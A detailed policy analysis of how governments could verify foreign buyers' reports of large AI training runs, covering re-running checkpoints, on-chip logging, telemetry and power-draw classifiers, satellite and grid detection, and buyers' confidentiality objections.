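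The computation needed for re-runs depends on how often the developer saves checkpoints. Suppose it saved one every hour during a 33-day run on all 35,000 chips, which gives about 800 intervals. If a tenth of the records were false, re-running 30 random intervals would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. This would take about a million chip-hours, nearly 4% of the original run, or about 44 days on 1,000 chips. With a checkpoint every six minutes, re-running 30 intervals on 1,000 chips would take four or five days, but the developer would have to store ten times as many checkpoints.

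Neither side would want to do this on the other's machines, so Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster" that both sides secure. The inspecting side provides and guards the chips so that nobody can fake the results. The recipient controls what leaves the building, which need be little more than a pass or fail, to keep its model from being stolen. Scher and Thiergart still consider the need for code access a major downside, because a leading model's code and weights could be among a government's most sensitive secrets.

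Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same numbers, partly because the hardware behaves slightly randomly. The inspector has to allow for these differences, which were small compared with the signs of a false record in the experiments that Baker and colleagues cite. It is harder to rule out a forged record that passes the re-run even though nobody did the original work. Inspectors can make forgery harder by requiring the developer to use its training data in a verifiably random order. But reinforcement learning generates its data during training, so nobody can fix the order in advance. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear which combination of tests would be enough. Developers now do more of their training with reinforcement learning, so this weakness matters more than it did when researchers first proposed re-running.

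### Logging on the chip and inspecting a sample

Re-running can confirm the work a recipient declares, but it can't find a run the recipient left out. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme that could do both. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) would briefly pause the chip and record a fingerprint of the model parameters held in its memory. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would read the fingerprints on a random sample of chips and ask for the transcript that explains each one. They would test the transcripts by re-running parts of them, without seeing the model or data directly. A fingerprint that matches no valid transcript would point to an undeclared run.

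A small sample is enough because a large run needs many chips. If a share f of the chips took part in a run, n random checks find at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a hidden 10^26 run occupied 37% of the 35,000 chips for the whole quarter. Inspectors would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of those chips with five checks, and a 99% chance with ten. If the run used 9% of the chips for a year, ten checks would give them only a 61% chance, and they would need 49 checks to reach 99%.

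The formula assumes that every chip that took part holds the evidence. In Shavit's main example, each chip records a fingerprint once every ten days on average, so a chip that worked on a run for 33 days would have a 96% chance of holding at least one. For a run of 10^25 FLOP that used every chip for 3.3 days, the chance falls to 28% per chip, though checking ten chips would still have a 96% chance of finding the run. A fingerprint recorded before the run crossed the threshold also proves little, because the developer could have stopped at that point. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, and an authority trying to catch runs of 10^26 FLOP would have to set the scheme's threshold at half that.

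Shavit calculates that inspectors would have to check about 60 chips a year at a company with 100,000 H100s to have a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within 30 days of its end. For a run the size of GPT-3, about 400 times smaller, they would have to check about 24,000 chips a year. To find runs of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world, Shavit estimates that an agency would need 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. This estimate assumes ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is somewhat more computing power than chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, so the staffing figure is still a reasonable guide if the agency knows where all the chips are, which the estimate also assumes.

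The design in Shavit's paper has several unsolved problems. Many chips already in use may lack the security features that the logging needs. Companies also use AI chips for work other than training, such as climate models, and inspectors would have to exempt some chips until they could reliably tell the two apart. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to check for damage as well as read the log.

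They would also have to check that the machine is real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which prosecutors accuse three men connected with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers.

### What a chip's own readings reveal

Telemetry is much easier to collect than transcripts. AI chips already measure their own power draw, temperature and memory use, and software can use these readings to infer what kind of work a chip is probably doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy when operators cooperated. It noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against deliberate evasion.

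Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, published such a test in June. They took nine standard readings once a second:

- how busy the processor and the memory were, and how much memory was in use
- power draw and temperature
- the clock speeds of the processor and the memory
- the rates at which data entered and left the chip

They collected these readings in 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as simulations and video processing. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise what the chip was doing. They then trained a classifier to detect from the readings whether a chip was training a model.

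The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. It was also over 99% accurate on the B200, which was not in its training data and is closely related to the GB300.

The classifier's results on disguised training varied more. For the hardest test, Rahman and Tajdari designed disguises with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. The final version caught 43% to 87% of these cases when its training data included no examples of the disguise, and every case once they added examples. An authority would therefore have to keep its classifier secret and update it often.

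Rahman and Tajdari expect training to remain detectable because it requires extra computation that a developer can spread out but can't remove without giving up the training. A chip performs about three times as many operations to train on a token as to process the same token in inference, because it also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

The accuracy of compute accounting depends on how many chip-hours the classifier gets wrong. In the Saudi company's illustrative quarter, 68 million chip-hours were not parameter updates. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of them as training, it would add about 2 million hours to the training total, far fewer than the 27.8 million that a 10^26 run uses. If it caught only 43% of the hours in a hidden run of that size, it would still flag about 12 million.

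That calculation is too optimistic because it treats the errors as independent. A disguise that works on one chip may well work on thousands of chips doing the same job, and the classifier might mislabel one unusual but harmless kind of inference every time.

The experiment was also tiny compared with a real data centre. Its runs used about 117 chip-hours in total, which the 35,000 chips would supply in 12 seconds, and no machine had more than eight chips. Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several chips at once, which is encouraging, but a frontier training run uses thousands of chips.

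Even a perfect classifier could confirm only how many chip-hours went into training, not whether they belonged to one large run or a hundred small ones. It would probably also count generating attempts for reinforcement learning as inference. The authority would still need the company's job records to add up the total for each model.

The readings do have large advantages in privacy and overhead. They contain no code, training data or model weights, and collecting them does not measurably slow the chip. According to Rahman and Tajdari, one method that uses more detailed measurements adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the time a job takes, so no company could leave it running.

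### Who controls the readings?

The main weakness is that the chip's operator runs the software that collects the readings, and could change them before anyone else sees them. This matters less when a customer rents chips, because the cloud provider controls the machines and can collect the readings itself. But the Saudi company owns its chips, so it could send the authority readings from harmless work, and the 98.2% accuracy would not help.

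Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if three protections are in place. The chip must take the readings in a way that the operator can't alter. It must sign them with a secret key held in the hardware, and mark them so that nobody can resend old readings. The monitoring software must start only if it is the approved version. A signature alone isn't enough, because it proves which chip sent a reading but not that the reading is true.

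Current chips have some of the parts needed to check a report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that Nvidia's H100 has secret keys built in during manufacture and checks that its firmware carries a valid signature. The H100 also counts its own floating-point operations, which would remove the need to guess what share of its peak performance was used. But Nvidia designed these counters for debugging software, and they aren't secure against an owner who wants to falsify them.

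Monfared, Ganji and colleagues write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that current commercial chips have no trustworthy way to monitor use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters. Nvidia's secure mode would not fully solve this, because the company excludes advanced physical attacks from what it protects against.

Baker and colleagues are also doubtful about relying on the chips' own security. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in comparable security features of its own and AMD's processors. Manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

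### Checks that need less trust in the chip

Monfared and colleagues try to do without any trusted readings. An outside computer sends the chip a new puzzle and times the answer. The answer takes longer if the chip is busy with other work, or if its memory is full and it has to fetch data from elsewhere. They tested four kinds of task: a search that many parts of the chip can share, a calculation that has to be done step by step, the matrix multiplications typical of AI, and a test of whether data is in the chip's own memory.

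These tests could help check one item in the account, the share of chips that are idle. If the Saudi company claimed that a fifth of its chips were idle, puzzles sent at random moments could test whether those chips were free. They could not reveal whether a busy chip was training a model or running one for customers. The puzzles also take computing time and power away from the company's own work. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements heuristic indicators rather than proofs, so a slow answer would be a reason to ask questions, not evidence of a violation.

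A more ambitious idea is to add a second, secure processor that monitors the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how such processors could issue a signed receipt for each job. A data centre could then use its receipts to prove that none of its jobs contributed to a forbidden run, and that the jobs together account for its whole capacity. This would leave very little guesswork in compute accounting, and the receipts need not reveal the company's models or data. Recipients may still object to the device itself, even if it keeps their information private.

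Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years. This version would put the second processor next to an existing AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. They expect building the same protection into the AI chips themselves to take three to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, however, classes all such designs as needing further research.

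Both sides would also have to trust the factory. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors thoroughly test one in every thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. Hiding a 10^26 run on 37% of the 35,000 chips would take nearly 13,000 compromised devices, and the inspectors would almost certainly find one. But factory tests would not detect changes the owner made after delivery.

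| Check | What the authority has to trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Job and billing records | The operator's records, or a customer's copy | Usable now |
| Classifying work from telemetry | The readings and the software that collects them | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Re-running declared work | A cluster that both sides secure | Needs research |
| Logging on the chip, with inspections | The firmware, and a complete list of chips | Needs research |
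| Timing and memory tests | The timing of the chip's answers | Early experiments |
| A second, secure processor | The processor, its enclosure and the factory | Needs research; no finished device |

An authority that had to check the Saudi company's reports next year could use only the first two methods and ordinary site visits. Scher and Thiergart argue that more access can often make up for missing technology. For example, inspectors could read the company's code once, while a job is running, and record the chips' power draw during that job. Later they could compare new measurements with that baseline without seeing the code again. They would still need measurements that the company could not falsify, which for now probably means meters outside the chip.

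## Can a report be checked against power use?

Electricity companies already bill data centres on the public grid using a meter that is separate from the chips. Large training runs use a lot of electricity, so an authority could compare a recipient's report with its electricity bills.

### What an electricity bill can rule out

Nvidia rates a server with eight H100s at 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that jobs draw about 80% of the rated power, or roughly 1 kilowatt per chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an average overhead, for cooling and other uses, of 9% for Google's data centres in 2025 and 44% for large data centres generally, and Parshall assumes 60% for small sites. An H100 therefore uses about 1.1 to 1.6 kilowatts including overhead.

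A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40% of peak, so:

energy = 70 million hours × 1.1 to 1.6 kilowatts ≈ 77 to 112 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

About 7,000 to 11,000 American households use that much electricity in a year.

The Saudi company's newer chips need less electricity for the same computation. A GB300 draws at most 1.4 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's maximum by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and the network. It takes that factor from a closely related Nvidia rack. If the servers also run at 80% of their rating, with overheads of 9% to 44%, each chip uses 2.1 to 2.8 kilowatts.

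| Use of the 35,000 GB300s | Chip-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, at 40% of peak | 27.8 million | 59–78 GWh |
| 10^26 FLOP with 8-bit numbers, at 50% of peak | 11.1 million | 24–31 GWh |
| All chips busy for 90 days | 75.6 million | 161–212 GWh |

An electricity bill can rule out a large training run only if the site used very little electricity. If it used less than 24 GWh in a quarter, the company could not have finished even the fast 8-bit run there. But that is about 15% of what a busy site uses, and the owner is unlikely to leave the site that idle, because it cost about $3 billion by Epoch AI's rule of thumb of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment.

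With every reported server at its maximum and an overhead of 40%, the site would draw about 119 megawatts, or 258 GWh over the quarter. If the electricity bill showed much higher use, the site would probably contain chips that the company had left out of its reports.

Most bills will fall between these limits, and the authority can't tell from them whether the company trained a model. Training and inference both keep chips busy, and a bill gives only the total electricity used. The authority could estimate the electricity needed for the declared inference and look for an excess, but these estimates are rough. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025) reports errors of 27% to 37% for estimates of training power based on the manufacturer's ratings, and 11.5% for a model fitted to measurements. A 16-bit run of 10^26 FLOP takes 37% of the quarter's chip-hours, so an estimate based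 on ratings could be wrong by nearly as much as the whole run. Demand also varies. Epoch AI finds that average use at large AI data centres is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. At the Saudi site, the difference between those two figures is about 52 GWh a quarter, close to the electricity needed for the run.

### How much could an operator hide from a perfect meter?

Better estimates would help with an honest company. With a dishonest one there is a further problem, because the energy a chip uses per operation isn't fixed:

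energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

An electricity meter measures only total use, and the same total can correspond to very different amounts of computation. On Nvidia's A100, an older chip, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured between 0.8 and 19.5 trillionths of a joule per operation, depending mostly on the number format. Even among 16-bit operations, the energy per operation varied by a factor of two.

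They calculated the most hidden work that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. The table applies their shares to 35,000 GB300s, which could perform 6.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at full 16-bit speed. This is only an illustration, since GB300s may behave differently from A100s.

| What the authority knows | Hidden work it can't exclude | On 35,000 GB300s in 90 days |
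|---|---|---|
| Total energy, and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 of capacity | 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Also the energy the declared work needs, from re-running it | 0.34 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Also that any hidden work resembles the AI jobs they measured | 0.071 | 4.8 × 10^25 |
| Also that the chip was never cold and idle | 0.059 | 4.0 × 10^25 |

The top figure can exceed the chip's capacity because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It is also a worst case that may be impossible to reach in practice. In tests, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy of an honest run while doing hidden work equal to as much as 0.41 of capacity. With a meter and a known number format, the true limit is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

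The lower rows depend on information that an authority can't get today. Re-running the declared work helps only if the authority also knows what clock speed the recipient's chips ran at, and it has no deployable way to check that. Without knowing the clock speed, the share stays at about 1. Even the bottom row would allow about 1.6 × 10^26 operations over a year, more than enough for a reportable run.

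All four rows assume that the declared work took place, which needs a separate check. Kimpson and colleagues also measured energy only on single A100s, using the chip's own counter, and they leave open how to extend the calculation to many chips. A meter at the edge of a site would add uncertainty from cooling and power conversion. Total energy is therefore most useful as a supplement to job records, for instance to test a claim that half the site was switched off.

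### The rhythm of a training run

Power readings taken several times a second reveal more than a total does. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data, then exchange results so that they all start the next round with the same updated parameters. The chips draw less power during the exchange (about 30% less in published measurements), and the cycle repeats about once a second. All the chips exchange results at the same time, so their dips in power add up. At the Saudi site, where the servers would draw about 68 megawatts excluding cooling, a 30% dip would be about 20 megawatts.

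Inference usually has no such rhythm. Customers' requests arrive and finish at different times, so the power goes up and down irregularly.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a way to find the rhythm with a single meter for a whole facility. The rhythm drifts because every round waits for the slowest chip, so one overheating chip or congested network link changes the pace of the whole run. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% once the rhythm drifted moderately. The paper instead uses a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that follows a faint signal as its frequency changes.

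When the operator didn't try to hide training runs, this method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also found every run when training was only a fifth of the site's AI load.

A simple meter would do, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary smart meters are much too slow, since those on American commercial buildings typically record every 15 minutes or every hour. An authority would have to install its own meter and seal it so that the operator can't tamper with it.

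With a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an innocent site would set off about three alarms a day, because a day contains 288 such periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the evidence from successive periods into one verdict. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms.

They also tested eight kinds of concealment. Seven hid at most 24% of five-minute periods. The strongest form of the eighth hid 73%, but the combined test still caught 87% of those runs within a day. For nearly all of the 13% that escaped, watching for longer would not have helped.

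However, in small training experiments, the strongest form of concealment needed 93% more computation to produce an equally good model. Another form needed 267% more, and the test caught all of those runs within six hours.

The extra computation needed to hide a run also makes compute accounting easier. If a hidden run needs 93% more computation, it takes about 54 million of the Saudi company's 76 million chip-hours instead of 28 million. The company would have to substantiate only about 29% of its hours to rule out such a run, compared with 63% before. An authority shouldn't rely on this yet, because the experiments used a model with 30 million parameters, and concealment may require less extra computation at the scale of a frontier run.

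The detection rates come from simulated power traces. The simulation of training draws on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to design their own model of inference and have not compared it with real power readings. If real inference is more regular than they assumed, there will be more false alarms.

Some harmless loads look like training. Processing a large batch of documents overnight can produce a similar cycle in power use, as can some scientific computing, and a chip's power-management system can create a slow oscillation. Equipment that smooths a data centre's load to protect the grid can hide training by flattening the signal. A site may have a good reason to install such equipment, and the authority would then need a meter between it and the chips.

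A more basic limitation is that the Saudi company trains models openly, so the meter would detect its declared training along with any other. The meter could show that training continued in July, after the June 3 end date the company reported, but it couldn't measure how many operations the extra training used. The method is most useful at a site that claims to do only inference, where any lasting training rhythm in the power use would need an explanation.

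### A probe on the chip's power cable

Measuring closer to the chip gives a clearer signal. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 ordinary recordings, covering training and inference on 17 openly available models and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other activity with 97% accuracy, even on models absent from its training data.

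The probe is about as accurate as Rahman and Tajdari's telemetry classifier, but an operator can't falsify the probe's readings in software. To mislead it, the operator has to change what the chip does.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tested disguised training, in 680 further recordings with four kinds of disguise. When the classifier had not been trained on the disguise being tested, it still detected at least 99% of cases for three of the four. For the fourth, it detected between 48% and 88%, which rose to at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at one feature of training. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. If a full run on the 35,000 chips slowed by the same amount, it would take 46 to 108 days instead of 33.

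An authority wouldn't need a probe on every chip, because a random sample of ten would almost certainly include one used in a run that occupies 37% of the site. Inspectors would have to choose the chips and move the probes without warning. They could probably use cheaper probes, since cutting the number of readings by a factor of 256 had little effect on accuracy.

The main obstacle is access, because someone has to open the servers and attach the probes. Gargiulo and Kulp think the authority would probably need continuous monitoring on site. They tested only one chip, so it is also unclear how well the method works on other hardware.

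Facility meters and probes are both what Baker and colleagues call off-chip analogue sensors. Companies could add them to existing data centres without replacing any chips, so they are quicker to introduce than new security features. But Baker and colleagues list sensor design, tamper-proof enclosures and predicting a job's power use as open problems.

### Sites missing from the reports

The authority can use bills, meters and probes to check only the sites it knows about. A supplier's government knows how many chips it approved for the Saudi company, so it could notice if some were missing. Chips the company had bought from smugglers or a rival manufacturer and installed elsewhere would be harder to detect.

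Satellites can find the largest sites. AI data centres give off so much heat that they usually need outdoor cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that a row of cooling towers is very unusual on a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do.

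This clue disappears below 10 megawatts. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a shipping container. One automated classifier of satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones. The 10-megawatt limit depends on that single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites.

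| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | Usually, but deliberate concealment might work |
| 10,000 | 10 months | Usually, if nobody hides it |
| 1,000 | 8 years | Unlikely |
| 100 | 80 years | No |

A single site too small for satellites to find is therefore also too small to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in any useful time. This is an argument for a high threshold, because at 10^25 FLOP the site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would need only ten months.

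Finding a site doesn't reveal what it is used for. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Epoch AI can estimate the power of a site's computing equipment from its cooling units, and expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimate of 85 megawatts for the Saudi site therefore implies a range of about 61 to 119 megawatts. Epoch AI often can't tell who is using the chips.

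Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing power on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. A small research group compiled it from mostly public sources and concentrated on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, so a broader search might find more.

### Looking for small sites in grid data

A developer could also spread a training run over many small sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that this weakens thresholds that depend on observing a whole cluster. However, such training costs more as the number of sites grows.

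Parshall investigated whether electricity data could reveal clusters of AI chips in the United States. The smallest cluster in the analysis has 16 H100s, the most that the 2025 draft treaty would allow without registration. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, it draws about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 average households, which practically rules out private homes as sites.

A small AI site with its own meter would stand out among commercial buildings more for how steadily it uses power than for how much it uses. About 943,000 of the country's 5.9 million commercial buildings use more than 25 kilowatts on average, but most use far more during the day than at night. Parshall measures steadiness with the load factor, a building's average power divided by its peak. A typical business has a load factor of about 0.5. In a sample of 796 buildings that used at least 50 kilowatts on average, only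 six usually exceeded 0.9.

Electricity companies already do similar detective work:

- Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers averaging more than 3.8 kilowatts, about a seventh of what the 16-chip site uses.
- In Malaysia, the national utility detected 5,133 electricity thefts through smart meters between 2021 and 2025.
- BC Hydro in Canada compared the power entering parts of its grid with the power its customers' meters recorded. Illegal cannabis growers had been stealing about 850 GWh a year, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The company cut the theft by more than 80%.

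The utilities were looking for unusually heavy use or stolen power. An AI site that paid its bills and sat inside a factory or office block would be harder to find, because the building's other power use could mask it. Parshall concludes that inspectors would have to visit such buildings, and estimates how many visits they would need.

The estimate starts with about 235,000 places where a 16-chip site would make up less than a fifth of the total load. A developer training with 8-bit numbers would need about 130 such sites to complete 10^26 FLOP within two years. Inspectors choosing places at random would need just under 3,000 visits a year for a 95% chance of finding at least one of these sites within two years. If the sites could also be inside much larger premises, the number of visits rises to 6,748 a year. For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency makes about 30,000 inspections a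 year.

A smaller run is harder to find because it needs fewer sites. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need only about 13, and inspectors would have to make 24,000 to 40,000 visits a year. All of these visit counts assume that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the chips. If inspectors found them only half the time, the number of visits would roughly double.

The estimates also leave out sites that generate their own electricity, and they are based on American buildings and meters. Steady loads may be more common in Saudi Arabia, where many buildings also need cooling at night, so a small AI site might stand out less there.

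### What could a foreign supplier obtain?

Parshall assumes that the authority trusts grid readings. This assumption is reasonable for a government searching its own territory, but the United States would need years of detailed electricity data from Saudi utilities and permission to inspect thousands of Saudi buildings. No chip buyer could grant this access, because the data and the buildings belong to others.

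| Check | What it needs from the recipient's side | Could a foreign supplier obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Nothing | Yes |
| Electricity bills | Copies from the company, ideally confirmed by the utility | Yes, as a licence condition |
| Facility meter | Permission to install and inspect a sealed meter | Possibly, for a large sale |
| Probes on chips | Regular access to the servers | Only with an unusually willing buyer |
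| National grid data | Utility records and inspections across the country | Hardly ever |

Electricity bills would be the easiest power records to require in an export licence, because buyers already receive them and they contain no code or customer data. The supplier's government should request them directly from the utility if it can, since the buyer could alter its own copies. In Saudi Arabia, that would still require trusting the state, which has a stake in both the national electricity company and Humain.

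A facility meter would add much more. It would also reduce the need for trust if the supplier's government chose the meter and could inspect the seals. Inspectors would not need access to the servers, so this arrangement is probably the most that a supplier could realistically ask of a commercial buyer. A cloud provider renting chips to a foreign customer could install meters in its own building without asking.

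To find undeclared sites, the supplier could use satellite images and its own intelligence without anyone's permission. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that aircraft could take more detailed pictures but would need access to the country's airspace. Finding smaller sites would be left to the recipient's government. Under an assurance between governments, it could search its own grid data and report what it found, though the supplier could do little to check whether the search was thorough.

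The supplier would also have to calibrate a facility meter before relying on it. Kimpson and colleagues recommend setting the alarm threshold with readings from the site itself during periods known to be free of training. At a new data centre, the licence could require the company to run a few weeks of agreed inference work for this purpose before its first large training run.

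## Why do recipients resist, and what could meet their objections?

No published export condition requires recipients to report their training runs, so no recipient has publicly refused to do so. The evidence about resistance comes from reactions to licences, quotas and customer checks, and from the information a report would reveal.

### What a competitor could learn

The details that make a report easy to check also make it valuable to competitors. Suppose the Saudi company reports a run of 10^26 FLOP on all 35,000 GB300s from May 1 to June 3. Officials would compare these figures to check the report. A competitor that saw them would know roughly when to expect a new model, how its training compares with that of earlier ones, and that the company had devoted its whole site to one model for a month. If the run had taken 60 days instead, the competitor might guess that the engineers had run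 into trouble.

The company would send these details to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American technology abroad. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the department from publishing licence information unless it decides that doing so is in the national interest, but a foreign company has no say in that decision. American developers might worry about leaks too. When BIS proposed its quarterly notices in 2024, it asked for comments on how to collect and store the answers.

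Cloud customers also worry that reporting to Amazon, Google or Microsoft may inform a competitor, because all three develop their own models. Heim and colleagues suggest a version that avoids this, in which the provider would see only proof that the customer had notified the government.

| Item | What a competitor could learn | Less revealing form | What officials would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | When to expect a new model | The month instead of the day | Some precision in checking the total |
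| Total FLOP | The model's rough cost and capability | A band, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26 | Most of the check against chips and dates |
| Number of chips | How much of its capacity the company is staking on one model | A band | The same check |
| Chip-hours by type of work | How the company trains, for example how much it relies on reinforcement learning | Exact figures for a custodian, a summary for officials | The chance to examine the details themselves |

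Reporting ranges instead of exact figures is the simplest protection, but it quickly makes a report impossible to check. Suppose the company reported 1 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, 20,000 to 50,000 chips and a duration of 30 to 60 days. The average speed could then be anywhere from 15% of the chips' peak to more than twice the peak, so officials would learn nothing from comparing the three answers.

A neutral custodian could solve this by receiving the exact figures and doing the arithmetic. It would tell BIS only that a run had crossed the threshold and whether the figures matched. The custodian would probably have to be in a third country, so that neither government could order it to hand over the files. BIS would rely on conclusions it couldn't examine, so the two sides would have to agree in advance when BIS could see the full report, for example when the figures don't match.

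Delaying the full report would also protect the company's plans while they were most valuable to competitors. When the run starts, the company could send BIS a hash, which is a short code computed from the report, and send the report itself after releasing the model. BIS could then recompute the hash to confirm that nobody had changed the report. But a hash gives officials no warning, so the company would still have to say openly that it was starting a run above the threshold.

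### How much power readings give away

A company might accept a written report but refuse detailed measurements. Gargiulo and Kulp cite studies in which researchers recovered the design and weights of neural networks from physical signals such as magnetic fields. Other researchers reconstructed users' text by observing which parts of a model were active. A buyer therefore has good reason to be wary of a foreign inspector who wants to attach a probe to its chips.

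The risk depends on the kind of reading. A chip's ordinary telemetry reveals little, but an operator can forge it. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe is harder to fool but takes far more detailed readings. They reduced the readings to about 39,000 a second with little loss of accuracy, but did not test whether that rate is low enough to protect a model.

The parties could also keep the raw readings inside the building. A sealed computer next to the probe could classify each five-second recording as training, inference or something else, send out only that label and delete the recording. The buyer could inspect every outgoing message, and a single label is too short to contain a model's weights. Both sides would still have to examine the computer before sealing it, the supplier to check that the labels would be accurate and the buyer to check that the computer would keep no copies of the recordings.

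### Why should a foreign buyer owe more than an American one?

Under the illustrative licence clause, the company in Riyadh would have to give BIS 30 days' notice of a training run of 10^26 operations. A company in Texas could do the same run on the same chips without telling the federal government, because Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that required such reports. A foreign buyer can reasonably ask why a training run is dangerous enough to report only if it happens abroad.

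The November 2026 rule already treats companies unequally because it exempts American-owned ones, as two Singaporean ministries pointed out in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026). A Singaporean cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence while an American competitor in Singapore uses the exemption.

One argument for treating foreign buyers somewhat differently is that the US government can compel reports from American developers but not from a company in Riyadh, so it has a reason to get a promise to report before the chips leave the country. But this only justifies securing the right to request reports, not making the foreign company routinely report what its American competitors may keep private.

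A reciprocal duty would meet the objection more directly. The licence could require the buyer to report only while American developers owe their own government an equivalent report. This would be fair to the buyer, but a change of president could end both duties at once, and the 2023 order lasted less than 15 months.

The United States and Saudi Arabia could also give each other the same details about their large training runs. Washington would probably refuse to share its leading developers' plans, but it might agree to exchange quarterly counts of runs above the threshold. These counts would reveal little about any one company where many companies train at this scale, but they would reveal more in Saudi Arabia, where there may be only one.

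The EU avoids the problem because its notification duty applies to developers of every nationality. A chip licence could accept a copy of the EU notice, so that the buyer would fill in only one form, the same one American companies use. The licence would still need its own rule for models that the buyer never offers in Europe.

### Could reports become a bargaining tool?

Some buyers may suspect that the supplier's government wants the information for other purposes. The draft export rule of March 2026 gave them grounds for suspicion. Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that American officials were considering new terms for exports of 200,000 chips or more. Foreign countries would have had to invest in American AI data centres or provide security guarantees. Saif Khan, a former national security official in the Biden administration, thought the rule could help stop chips from reaching China,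 but he also said its worldwide licence requirements raised concerns that the Trump administration would use them "as negotiation leverage with allies rather than for security."

The Commerce Department confirmed that it was discussing new rules and called the Biden framework "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". It said it would follow the model of its deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, in which both countries agreed to invest in the United States. The department thus openly linked chip exports to investment, but neither its statement nor Khan's was about training reports.

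Training reports could add to this leverage. If BIS knew that the Saudi company planned to start a large run in September, American trade negotiators could find out when a delayed shipment would hurt most. An intelligence agency might also be interested in the reports, for example if the company trained models for the Saudi armed forces.

The illustrative clause lets BIS use reports only to enforce the licence and assess national security risks. That is weak protection, because "national security" is a broad term and the buyer could rarely find out whether officials had broken the promise. A deadline would be easier to monitor. If BIS had to decide on each shipment within 60 days, on published grounds, the buyer would at least notice when a decision was late or the grounds had changed. A custodian would also help, since trade negotiators can't use a buyer's timetable if their government doesn't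 have it.

### Fear of a hidden switch

China has made the most prominent accusation that American chips contain hidden controls. On July 31, 2025, its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors (concealed ways into a device) in the H20 chip. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips. It also claimed that American experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Its public notice gave no technical evidence of a backdoor.

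Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote in a company blog post that the chips contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He also argued against adding such features because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them.

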